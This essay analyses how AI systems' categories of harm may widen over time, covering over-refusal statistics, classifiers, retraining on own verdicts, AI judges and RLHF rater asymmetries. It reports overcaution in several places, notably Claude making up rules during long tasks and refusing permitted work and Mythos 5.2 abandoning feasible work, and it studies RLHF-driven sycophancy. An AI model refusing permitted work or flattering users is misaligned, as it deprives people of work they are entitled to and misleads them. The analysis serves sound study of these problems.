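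But the rise didn't continue. In June 2026, Anthropic reported very low over-refusal rates for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on its usage-policy, wellbeing and bias tests. A month later, it reported that Opus 5 had among the lowest rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, states that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests".

Opus 5.5 moved in the opposite direction from Sonnet 5 on security work. Of the models Anthropic tested, it helped most often with harmless and ambiguous security tasks and refused malicious ones least often. Its tendency to err towards permissiveness counts against the expectation that each generation's category of harm will be a little wider than the last.

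OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, and is also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add needless caveats. In signal detection terms, Astra is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, rather than just having a different threshold for refusal, so the trade-off behind the 0.89 correlation can be reduced. But OpenAI was evaluating its own model, and results like these depend heavily on the questions used. Pattison and colleagues, for example, found that GPT-5.4 was the most restrictive family they tested.

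The measured refusal rate depends heavily on the test prompts. On RefusalBench, a public leaderboard from appliedscientific, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33% of the harmless prompts, more than 140 times the 0.23% it refused in Anthropic's test. Grok 4.20 refused 3% of the RefusalBench prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 4%. Opus 4.6 also refused 33%, so the category didn't widen between the two Opus versions even on this much harsher test.

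OpenAI warns that scores from different system cards are generally not directly comparable, because its policies, graders and test sets change. This makes creep hard to detect. The developer uses its current policy to decide which requests count as harmless. If that policy came to treat more requests as harmful, a model that refused them would be scored as correct. Human concept creep could then enter through the policy while the over-refusal rate stayed near zero. To detect it, someone would have to test successive models on the same prompts, keeping the labels from the first year.

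A model can also be cautious without refusing. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 200 books that Americans had tried to remove from schools or libraries and 200 that they hadn't. Only 30 of 40,800 replies (0.07%) were refusals, but warnings such as "mature content" appeared 8 to 15 percentage points more often in replies about the challenged books.

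Yu and colleagues conclude that the models' policy has shifted from refusing to warning, but they tested the models only once, so they can't show a shift. They also count warnings generously. The prompt that produced the largest gap asked why a book had been challenged, and a truthful answer will often mention explicit content. Still, anyone who tracked only refusals would miss a category that had widened through warnings.

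### The filters around the model

Refusal rates also leave out classifiers, which are separate systems that check requests and replies and can block them or pass them to a weaker model. People have at times deliberately widened the category these systems use.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes safeguards that stop the model from doing certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5.1 is a separate release of the same model with different safeguards. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi estimated that the classifiers on the earlier Fable 5 fired on something like 5% of an ordinary user's queries, and called the range of biology questions that triggered them "sometimes comically" broad. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi reported that the classifiers on Opus 5 triggered 85% less often, partly because they now allowed the analysis of source code. On the same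 traffic, that would be under 1% of queries. With Opus 5.5, Anthropic chose a temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model out of its restrictions) while it worked on the false alarms.

The threshold formula justifies some of this widening. A miss does more harm when the model could do more damage, and in the running example each doubling of that harm lowers the best threshold by about 0.23. OpenAI decided to train Astra to refuse more, and over a broader range of subjects, when a user has been flagged as potentially high-risk. The formula also justifies this if those users send harmful requests more often, because a higher base rate lowers the best threshold. This justification wouldn't automatically apply to a guardian AI with growing powers to detect and prevent harm, because those powers don't make a stranger's biology experiment any more dangerous.

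Anthropic also added a new kind of case. Fable 5 launched with limits on requests to help develop advanced language models. Its system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, attributes them to concern about speeding up other developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Users could not see the limits at first. The Russian news report *Anthropic отрицает, что обучала Claude саботажу пользователей* ("Anthropic denies training Claude to sabotage users", 2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that they affected about 0.03% of traffic. Anthropic dropped the secrecy after two days, and its spokesman Edwin Arbus later called it a mistake. This was a deliberate horizontal expansion with an author, a date and a stated reason, so critics could attack it within days, which they could not do with a drift in a model's weights.

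The same report's closest example of a standard that tightens while a model works comes from long tasks. Arbus said that during these tasks Claude sometimes starts following rules it made up, so strictly that it refuses to do things it is allowed to do. Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, left feasible work unfinished in 6–13% of medium and hard programming sessions, compared with 4% for Fable 5.1. In open-ended research tasks of medium difficulty, Mythos 5.2 stopped without running an experiment in 63% of sessions.

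These rules may have nothing to do with harm, and a model may give up early for reasons other than caution. But Anthropic didn't intend this behaviour, and it changed from one version to the next in the direction that creep predicts. Users can ask Claude to reconsider its rules and drop them, and Anthropic later found in tests that changing the instructions and the surrounding software reduced the early stops.

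## Retraining on a system's own verdicts and on shifting human labels

Rewriting a model's instructions can correct a tendency that comes from them, but a shift in the weights is harder to undo, and later models can inherit it. Human labels are expensive, so developers often train new systems on an older system's verdicts. If a guardian's developers record the experiments it stopped as threats, its successor will learn to classify similar experiments as threats, and borderline rulings can build on one another as they could in an archive of precedents.

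### A boundary that moves a little each round

Suppose the developers train a successor once a year. Let s be how far the threshold has moved since the beginning, so that s starts at 0 and a negative s means a wider category. Each round, a cautious push (the next section deals with where it might come from) lowers the threshold by a fixed amount a. Labels from an independent source, which still put the boundary where it began, pull it back by a fraction b of the distance it has moved:

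new s = s − a − b × s

One way to read b is as the share of the training that uses independent labels, while the rest copies the predecessor's verdicts.

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the threshold falls by 0.1 in the first round. In the second it falls by another 0.1 and recovers 0.02, so s is −0.18. Each step is a fifth smaller than the one before, and s approaches −a/b = −0.5, where the pull equals the push. In the running example, the threshold settles at 1.5 instead of 2, and the guardian intervenes 6,770 times instead of 2,360. With b = 0, nothing pulls the threshold back, and it falls without limit.

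| Rounds of retraining | Threshold, b = 0.2 | Interventions | Threshold, b = 0 | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2,360 | 2.0 | 2,360 |
| 5 | 1.66 | 4,890 | 1.5 | 6,770 |
| 10 | 1.55 | 6,100 | 1.0 | 15,950 |
| 20 | 1.51 | 6,690 | 0.0 | 50,050 |

The first few independent labels matter most. If b is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the threshold settles at 1 and the guardian intervenes nearly seven times as often as at the start. If b is 0.05, the threshold settles at 0 and the guardian stops half of everything it reviews.

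This illustration uses invented numbers and is not a forecast. A real push might vary from round to round or fade, and if it were negative, the category would narrow by the same arithmetic. If a is 0, copying alone doesn't widen the category, but with no pull, small random errors in each copy would add up and the boundary would wander in either direction.

### Prevented catastrophes leave no label

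The pull depends on labels that don't come from the guardian's own verdicts, and there may be none for the cases it stops, because nobody can check whether those cases would have ended in catastrophe. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, a term from a 2017 paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues about bail. A defendant jailed until trial can't miss the court date or commit another crime outside, so, as *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, the judge's decision means nobody can observe the outcomes that a risk-assessment tool is supposed to predict.

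Lenders see outcomes only for the loans they approve. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. When an AI system would have refused a loan that a human officer approved, the company could check the AI's judgment against the repayment record. When the AI would have approved a loan that the officer refused, there was no repayment record to check. Lenders notice their bad loans because they lose money on them, but when they turn away good borrowers, the borrowers bear the harm and the lender never learns of the mistake.

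A guardian is in the same position as the lender. While its threshold is 2, it lets through every event that scores between 1.5 and 2, which in the running example means about 4,400 harmless events and 9 real threats. Its developers can then see that nearly all of these events turn out to be harmless. Once the threshold has fallen to 1.5, the guardian stops them all, so the developers get no new evidence about how such events turn out. The missing labels don't push the boundary outwards themselves, but without them the developers lose evidence that could bring it back after something else has pushed it. Records from before the change still help if the developers keep them and the world hasn't changed much.

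The same gap makes it hard to replace a strict system with a lenient one. D'Amour describes a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues for comparing a live system with a proposed one. The uncertainty grows with the share of cases that the live system refuses and the new one would accept. A stricter replacement is easy to test because the old system accepted the additional cases it would refuse, so their outcomes are known. Testing a more lenient replacement on the old system's records requires guessing what would have happened in the cases the old system refused.

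People do guess at the missing outcomes. Doctors who predict whether patients will recover brain function face a similar problem, because treatment decisions determine which patients' outcomes are ever observed. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' judgements of what would have happened, and treats them as imperfect. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes another approach, which it attributes to De-Arteaga and colleagues: find cases that several decision makers consistently reject, and assume that these would have turned out badly. That is reasonable when the decision makers are people with different habits. But ten copies of one guardian will agree about amateur biology whether or not they are right, and this rule would treat their agreement as the correct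 label.

### Looking only where the system already looks

Some interventions do produce a label. A guardian that opens suspicious shipments finds out what was inside, but only for the shipments it opens. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) gives a similar example, in which child welfare agencies know some outcomes only for the families they chose to investigate.

Predictive policing is the best-known case of this kind of retraining going wrong. The programs use past crime records to decide where to send officers, and the officers' findings then go into those records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this as an urn holding balls of two colours, one for each of two districts. Each day the police draw a ball and send their only officer to that district. If the officer finds a crime, the police put the ball back with another of the same colour,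 which makes that district more likely to be drawn again.

If both districts have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on chance and on the starting mix of balls, so the program never learns that the districts are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, the officer eventually spends all his time in the second district. Residents report crimes no matter where the officer is, so their reports serve as the independent labels. The table applies Ensign and colleagues' formula to the districts with rates of 10% and 11%, which have 48% and 52% of the crime.

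| Weight on residents' reports | Share of patrols sent to the 11% district |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 91% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% |

Residents' reports greatly weaken the feedback loop, but some distortion remains as long as the system gives any weight to what officers find themselves. This distortion arises even when officers and residents both record crime accurately, as Ensign and colleagues assumed.

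The parallel with a guardian has limits. The legal meaning of "crime" stays the same and only the suspicion attached to a place changes, which is more like the rising score for amateur biology than a falling threshold. There is also only one officer, so the loop can move him from one district to another but cannot produce more patrols. A guardian with plenty of capacity could become more suspicious of one field without becoming less suspicious of any other.

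### Models trained on their own output

Engineers have long known that a system can reinforce its own mistakes. In self-training, a model labels new data and then learns from the labels it is most confident about. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of systems that detect objects in images, describes how a model that starts out biased adds its biased labels to the training set, becomes more confident in them, and adds more of the same kind in the next round. This is the case in which b = 0.

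In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models behave this way. They gave small and medium-sized models one of seven traits, such as superstitious optimism, flattery or contempt for humanity, and then trained each new generation on text the previous one had written. Another model scored the strength of the trait from 1 to 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth generation or later, the score rose at least 15 points above the first trained model's.

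When the models imitated documents their predecessors wrote, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. When they imitated chat replies, it grew under only a few settings, and the effect was fragile. One model became steadily more superstitious when it started from 24 examples, but with 26 the trait almost vanished by the sixth generation. With enough data, a trait could survive for 20 generations without getting stronger. Each generation in these experiments started again from the same original model, and Roe and colleagues think that imitation loses a little each time.

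The result changed with preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of replies to favour one over the other. The favoured reply came from the latest model and the rejected one from the original, and each generation continued from the weights of the last. The traits grew over a wide range of settings, in some runs until they could hardly get any stronger. Starting each generation from the original model mostly removed the effect. In terms of the simple model, continual preference training supplies a steady push but no pull, which restarting adds.

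Roe and colleagues are somewhat reassured that amplified traits usually spoiled the model's writing. The superstitious model ended up replying in strings of lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. That safeguard probably wouldn't apply to a widening category of harm, because a guardian can flag more shipments and still write as fluently as before. However, none of the seven traits was a category, and the experiments used little data and only 12 test questions for each trait. They are good evidence that self-training doesn't automatically make a tendency keep growing, but weaker evidence about how a boundary between harmful and harmless would move.

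Experiments on learned associations, which are closer to categories, have given mixed results. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a very small model for five rounds on biographies it had written itself, and measured how strongly it linked occupations with gender. When each biography began with a few words from a real one, the gap between how well the model recognised men's and women's occupations rose from 13 to 19, and a separate measure of social bias doubled. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap rose to 19 by the second round but fell back to 13 by the fifth.

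Proskurina and colleagues seem to overstate their point that bias rose before the usual measures of quality showed serious damage. The model kept getting better at predicting its current training text, but that text was increasingly its own output. Its score on a general knowledge test fell from 42% to 32% in one setting and to 25%, about the level of random guessing, in the other.

A checker outside the loop seems to make gains level off. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (2026), a model trained on its own answers only after a separate program had verified them. Its score rose by 7.2 in the first round and 1.9 in the second on easier problems, and by 5.1 and then 2.8 on harder ones. The study tested ability and had only two rounds, but its shrinking gains match what the model with b above 0 predicts. No comparable verifying program exists for most of what a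 guardian prevents.

### How noise turns into a lean

A push toward one answer can arise even if nobody rewards caution. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed groups of 12 faces to 50 people for half a second per group and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers gave the answer "sad" 65% of the time.

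The cause was noise in the labels. The network reproduced the 3-point lean when it was trained on accurate labels, but called every group sad when it was trained on random labels, 53% of which said "sad". If the pictures give no clue to the label, the network is right most often when it always gives the more common answer, even if that answer has only a small majority in the training data.

Labels for borderline threats are likely to be noisy too. If labellers call amateur biology experiments threats 53% of the time, more or less at random, a successor might call nearly all of them threats. But the effect favours whichever label is more common, and most of a guardian's cases are labelled "harmless", so overall it should narrow the category. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, similarly reports that two older language models labelled too little text as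 abusive. The researchers who tested them linked this to training data in which most examples weren't abusive.

Glickman and Sharot then showed new participants the network's answers after they had given their own. Over 300 trials, the share of groups that participants called sad in their own answers rose from about 50% to 56%, and it reached 61% in the last block. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias toward "sad" stayed about the same. So human labels are not always independent. Labellers who work beside a guardian may come to judge threats roughly as it does, and their labels would then do less to correct it.

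### Labels from an AI judge

Developers also use a separate AI model, often called a judge, to label another system's training data. Some judges label more things as harmful than people do, and some label fewer.

*Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human ones on 7,838 texts and found 86% agreement. GPT-5-mini labelled 748 texts as hate that humans had not, and did not label as hate 299 that humans had. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a model from Mistral labelled 60% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech and one from Qwen 53%, while Zephyr missed much of the harmful content. *Protect* (2025), on safety filters for businesses, reports that an AI teacher changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly by clearing items that had been wrongly marked as failures. A filter trained on the revised labels would have a narrower category of harm, and probably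 a better one if the teacher was right.

The wording of the question matters as much as the choice of judge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had AI models label 25,974 German TikTok comments on immigration. GPT-5.2 flagged 30.2% of them when asked in a single question whether a comment was hostile to immigrants. It flagged 21.8% when asked first whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration policy, and then whether it portrayed them negatively. Hakimi and colleagues point out that the second figure is close to the 21.7% that human labellers flagged in a smaller sample. But that sample included extra comments that GPT-5.2 had flagged, so humans would probably have flagged a smaller share of the whole collection, about 17% by a rough calculation.

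They then trained small classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against human judgements. Classifiers trained on human labels raised an average of 2.13 false alarms for every miss. The figure was 2.15 with GPT-5.2's two-question labels and 3.23 with Qwen's, so training on AI labels needn't widen a category. But classifiers trained on AI labels were more confident in their mistakes. Those trained on human labels made 2–14% of their errors with more than 90% confidence, compared with 11–30% for GPT-5.2's labels and 21–39% for Qwen's. Many moderation systems send only uncertain cases to human reviewers, who would therefore see and correct fewer of these errors.

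A judge that never changes can shift a category only once. If its boundary is 0.5 below that of the human labellers, every system trained on its labels will move towards that boundary and stay there. For the category to keep widening, the judge would have to change, for example if each new system became the judge for the next.

### Definitions inherited from people

A model trained only on human labels learns the definitions its labelers held at the time. If people's definitions widen, as psychologists' analyses of journals suggest some did, the model's category can widen without any fault in the training. In the simple model, suppose the boundary in the independent labels falls by 0.02 a round. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the guardian's threshold ends up 0.4 below the human one, and the two go on falling together. The independent labels keep the guardian's threshold near the human one but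 don't stop both from falling.

Labellers' definitions are less firm than they appear in a dataset. In Hakimi and colleagues' pilot study, people who answered a single question about hostility agreed only slightly more often than chance, so the researchers split the question in two. Agreement improved but remained moderate. Labellers' definitions might also shift as they work. The students in Levari's experiments widened their categories when clear cases became rare. A moderator whose employer's filters already remove the worst posts is in a similar situation, and usually isn't told which answers were right.

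*PSYCHOSAFE* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) found that definitions of harm also differed and overlapped across the 16 public safety benchmarks from which it collected 54,109 potentially harmful prompts. The researchers grouped similar labels and chose five of the groups for training. One group, "substance use", covers requests about alcohol and tobacco as well as drugs, and another, "weapons", runs from conventional arms to biological agents. Merging lists like this can widen a category horizontally, because the merged group includes cases that only one benchmark listed as harmful. However, the researchers' category was narrower than the combined list, because they left out many groups and told the model to treat educational questions as ordinary ones.

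Written policies can change a category most directly. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), GPT-5-Nano labelled replies under a policy that combined a basic test for harmful content with a clause, added by the company deploying the system, about replies that commit to assisting. Its labels matched existing human labels in 92% and 93% of cases. A filter adapted to such labels learns the company's clause along with the basic test.

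*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) switched four AI judges from a strict policy to a lenient one, and all four changed their verdicts strongly and in the right direction. They also changed some verdicts when the policy was reworded without changing its meaning. Someone who edits the guidelines only for clarity could therefore make the judges stricter or more lenient by accident. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) hypothesizes that safety training gives judges such firm views about the standard severe harms that a changed policy hardly affects their verdicts on them. If so, a guardian's verdicts on the worst cases would stay fixed, and new policies would mostly change its verdicts on milder ones.

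Policies and training methods have changed between real models. OpenAI trained o3 to refuse harmful requests, but it trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) calls safe completion, which focuses on whether the reply is safe. A request on a sensitive subject can then get a partial answer instead of a refusal, so this change looks more like a narrowing than a widening. The category a successor inherits may also differ in kind, as it did here when the focus moved from which requests to refuse to what a reply may contain.

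There is little evidence on whether harm labels have widened over the years. Comparing old datasets with new ones doesn't settle it, because the posts, the labellers and the instructions all differ. Labelling the same posts under old and new guidelines would work better, much as Fabiano and Haslam compared how often the same people were diagnosed under two editions of the psychiatric manual.

### Later training that wears a category down

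Much of what happens to a model after safety training works against widening. Developers who adapt a safety-trained model to other work often find that it refuses less, even if the new training has nothing to do with harm. In the simple model, this is a push toward narrowing.

Research on how models forget makes this unsurprising. In *How Do Large Language Models Learn Concepts During Continual Pre-Training?*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 real concepts invented names, taught models facts about them, and then trained the models on unrelated biographies. The models' knowledge of the concepts weakened, and the concepts they had learned most strongly tended to weaken most. Similar concepts also interfered with one another. GPT-2 Large gave the right answer an average probability of 0.76 when it learned a concept alongside unrelated ones, but 0.58 when the others were closely related.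 If "threat" behaves in the same way, teaching a guardian about fraud or negligence might make its concept of threat less precise. However, Yao and colleagues measured the loss of facts, and a less precise category could be wider or narrower than the old one.

The parts of a model that produce refusals, known as a circuit, also change during safety training. *SafeEvo* (2026) tracked this circuit in Llama 3 8B over several stages of training and found that it drifted gradually, with its similarity to the untrained model's circuit falling to about 0.60. The model's verdicts could stay the same despite this drift, since *SafeEvo* also found that several different circuits can do the same job. An overseer who looked only at a guardian's internals could therefore report drift when its category hadn't changed.

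A developer that notices its model refusing too little will probably repeat the safety training with its current policy and labels. Erosion therefore gives people a regular chance to reset the category. Whether they restore the old boundary depends on whether they kept the old cases and labels for comparison.

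## Feedback that rewards caution

In the retraining model, the threshold keeps falling only while something pushes it down, most likely feedback. If the people who rate a guardian's decisions forgive a needless intervention more readily than a missed threat, training on their ratings will lower the threshold.

### How ratings move a threshold

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually show raters two replies to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then train a reward model, a separate network that scores replies, so that the gap between two scores predicts how often raters prefer one to the other. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and each additional point multiplies the odds that raters prefer the higher-scoring reply by about 2.7. Finally, they train the main model to produce high-scoring replies without straying far from its earlier behaviour.

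Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a behaviour more common. In the idealised case they analyse, training multiplies each reply's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A behaviour becomes more common if the replies that show it have larger multipliers, on average, than the replies that don't.

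Suppose a guardian stops a borderline biology experiment 20% of the time, odds of 1 to 4, and raters prefer stopping it in three comparisons out of four. The score gap is then ln 3, or 1.1. With β = 1, training triples the odds, and the guardian stops the experiment 43% of the time. With β = 2, the odds rise ninefold, and it stops the experiment 69% of the time. If raters had instead preferred letting it go ahead in three comparisons out of four, training at β = 1 would have cut the rate to 8%. Tripling the odds changes the rate little when the guardian almost always makes the same choice. If it stops an event once in 1,000 times, it would then stop it about three times in 1,000.

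If each additional point of threat score multiplies the odds of intervention by 20, then tripling the odds for every event has the same effect as lowering the threshold by 0.37 points. If each year's training starts from last year's model and the raters keep the same preference, the threshold falls by 0.37 points a year, nearly four times the push in the retraining table.

A few strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. For example, the guardian might have ten ways to let the experiment proceed. Raters prefer nine of them to stopping it by 60 to 40, but 99% prefer stopping to the tenth, which ends in disaster. The average log-odds are negative, so gentle training (a small β) makes the guardian let the experiment proceed less often than before, even though raters favoured proceeding in nine of the ten comparisons. Stronger training would mostly remove the tenth reply and keep the others.

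Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's mistaken belief. For each factual question in a set, they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, the replies that agreed scored higher on average. They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the model wrote more replies, the chosen reply agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. So this kind of training does not inherently push a model in one direction, and anyone who expects it to widen a category of harm has to explain why raters would favour caution.

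### The asymmetry argument

One explanation is that everyone knows when a guardian AI lets a catastrophe through, and the public blames its overseers, but nobody can prove that an experiment it stopped was harmless. Overseers therefore penalise misses and seldom penalise false alarms, and a system trained on their penalties learns to stop more activities.

In the running example, suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, which puts the best threshold at 1.5. If the overseers hear about every miss but only one false alarm in ten, training gives each false alarm, on average, a tenth of the weight it should have. This has the same effect as treating a miss as 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

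| A miss counts as | Best threshold | Threats caught (of 100) | Harmless events flagged | Also the result if a miss costs 1,000 and overseers hear of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 false alarms | 1.50 | 93 | 6,700 (7%) | every false alarm |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0.73 | 99 | 23,200 (23%) | one false alarm in 10 |
| 100,000 false alarms | about 0 | nearly all | 51,400 (51%) | one false alarm in 100 |

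Feedback pushes the guardian towards caution only if overseers weight a miss far more heavily than a false alarm, as they well might after a disaster. Harmless events vastly outnumber threats, so at a threshold of 1.5 the guardian misses about 7 threats and raises about 6,700 false alarms. Even if only one false alarm in 100 reached the overseers, they would receive 67 complaints about overreach and 7 reports of misses. A developer who weighted every report equally would end up with a threshold of about 2.3.

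If overseers miss a constant share of false alarms, the AI's threshold for calling something a catastrophe drops to a new level and stays there. For the category to keep widening, overseers would have to hear about a smaller and smaller share of the false alarms. That could happen if people stopped complaining because their earlier complaints had no effect.

### What people do when a chatbot refuses

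The premise that needless interventions go unnoticed fails for chatbots, because users tend to vote against refusals. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see replies from two models and pick the better one or call a tie. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons. Refusals on ethical grounds, such as "I can't help with that because it may be harmful", won 8%, and only 4% when the other model gave an ordinary reply. Refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of live data, won 16%, so people seem to mind a model's disapproval more than its inability to answer.

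Some of those refusals were surely right. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them as potentially harmful. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the others, which were often jokes or questions about cheating in video games. Voters therefore disliked even refusals that a safety team would have defended.

Feedback can also favor a false answer over a refusal. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals. When refusals were infrequent, adding an explanation raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but participants were still more satisfied with a chatbot that never refused.

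A vote is an unusual kind of feedback because the website asks for it. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what users do without being asked. The same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one, partly by chance, so Kireyev could compare how often users wrote again after refusals and after answers. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and conversation log with enough data for a precise estimate, users were 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to write again after a refusal. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of 2023. The other six showed no distinguishable effect. One of those estimates, for GPT-3.5, was positive, which Kireyev attributes to persistent users retrying the refused request.

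People notice refusals, but their behaviour doesn't always show it. Users who leave also stop rating, so a developer who trains only on the ratings of those who remain will undercount false alarms.

Training on users' reactions has tended to favour leniency. Meta trained a reward model on people's heart reactions to its chatbot's replies. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), this reward model sometimes penalised valid refusals, because people rarely give them a heart. The developers combined it with a separate reward for safety. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on improving conversational models in production, describes a similar problem with thumbs-up ratings. People often gave them at the end of a chat, where flattery is common, and the team decided against training directly on such signals.

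Users' reactions may also teach a model little about which refusals are right. In the user study *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the way the chatbot responded accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate participants found its reply, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Feedback like this can raise a threshold, but it does little to help a system tell a dangerous request from a harmless one.

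### Raters who did reward caution

The best evidence for the asymmetry argument comes from paid raters. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes training an early assistant using conversations in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies and were asked to choose the more harmful of two. The researchers largely let the workers decide what "harmful" meant. About 20 people supplied roughly 80% of the data.

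An empty refusal is almost never the more harmful reply, so it scored almost perfectly on that question. *Constitutional AI* (2022), by the same team, reported that the resulting assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after an objectionable one it could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The team attributed this to crowdworkers rewarding evasiveness.

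People hired to provoke a chatbot lose nothing when it refuses, whereas visitors to Chatbot Arena usually want an answer. This difference seems to explain the opposite results better than a general human preference for caution does. Raters penalize a needless refusal if it inconveniences them or if the question they are asked makes them consider it. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) fits this account. In its experiments, reward models trained only on harmlessness did best on safety tests, except on tasks where a suitable answer should score higher than a refusal.

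Developers can therefore deliberately penalize false alarms in training, and some now do. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) pairs each safe prompt with a helpful reply, labelled as preferred, and a needless refusal, labelled as rejected. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), half the reward on harmless prompts came from GPT-5-mini, which checked whether each reply was a refusal. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls it inaccurate to blame the training method for the needless refusals of 2023's chatbots. All this shows that developers can correct a push toward caution once they notice it. They noticed this one because users complained and anyone can check whether a chatbot will explain how to kill a computer process.

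In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the same Arena replies and found that their bias differed from that of users. Shapira and colleagues think their results support replacing human raters with explicit rules or oversight by other models to avoid inheriting human biases, but oversight by other models may introduce a different bias.

| Judge | Ethical refusals: won | Lost | Tied | Effect on chance of winning, ethical refusal | Effect, technical refusal |
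|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 8% | 51% | 41% | −32 points | −20 points |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 50% | 19% | −12 points | −20 points |
| Llama 3 70B | 27% | 58% | 15% | −23 points | −29 points |

The effects in the last two columns come from a regression that controls for reply length and similarity to the prompt. They are the fairer comparison because the AI judges declared far fewer ties than people did, and so gave more wins of every kind. GPT-4o penalised technical refusals exactly as much as users did, but ethical refusals much less. Pasch calls this moderation bias and suggests that safety training has taught the judges to treat refusals as responsible behaviour.

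Even so, both judges preferred ordinary replies to refusals. A model trained on their verdicts would still be penalized for refusing most prompts, but less than if it were trained on users' preferences. This bias, like any judge's, would build up only if each new model judged the next. Pasch compared only two judges, at a single point in time, and took no position on whether users or judges were right.

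### Less flattery without more refusal

Users reward both agreement and compliance, so a single tendency to please people might produce both. If so, training a model to flatter less should also make it refuse more, and developers could accidentally lower its threshold for treating a request as harmful. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) tested this link in three Qwen3.5 models of different sizes.

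They trained each model on 1,000 flattering replies mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, they also added a pattern of internal activity during training that they had found to accompany flattery. Because the pattern already produced some of the flattery, the model learned less of it from the data and flattered less once they removed the pattern. In the largest model, the share of flattering replies was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary training on the same data, but refusals of 296 plainly harmful requests rose by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, flattery fell by 43 points and refusals fell by 7.1 points.

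The link appeared only when the user pressured the model. Wang and colleagues added a sentence of praise, trust or disappointment to each harmful request, urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on flattering replies had cut the largest model's refusals of these requests by 27.7 points, and training with the added pattern restored 26.4 of those points.

Since all the requests were harmful, the experiment can't show whether a less flattering model refuses more harmless ones. It does suggest that a model's threshold for harm is mostly separate from its eagerness to please, so a general change in one need not change the other. Pressure is the exception, and a guardian AI might face pressure in the opposite direction, toward intervening. If an anxious minister insisted that a laboratory was a threat, a sycophantic guardian would agree. No one seems to have tested whether pressure to intervene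 makes a model classify more things as threats.

### Whose ratings a guardian would receive

The people a guardian protects would mostly notice the threats it failed to stop. Most false alarms would affect strangers, and nobody would notice the absence of a medicine that a stopped experiment might have produced. Feedback from the people it protects fits the asymmetry argument well, though there would be little of it because real catastrophes are rare.

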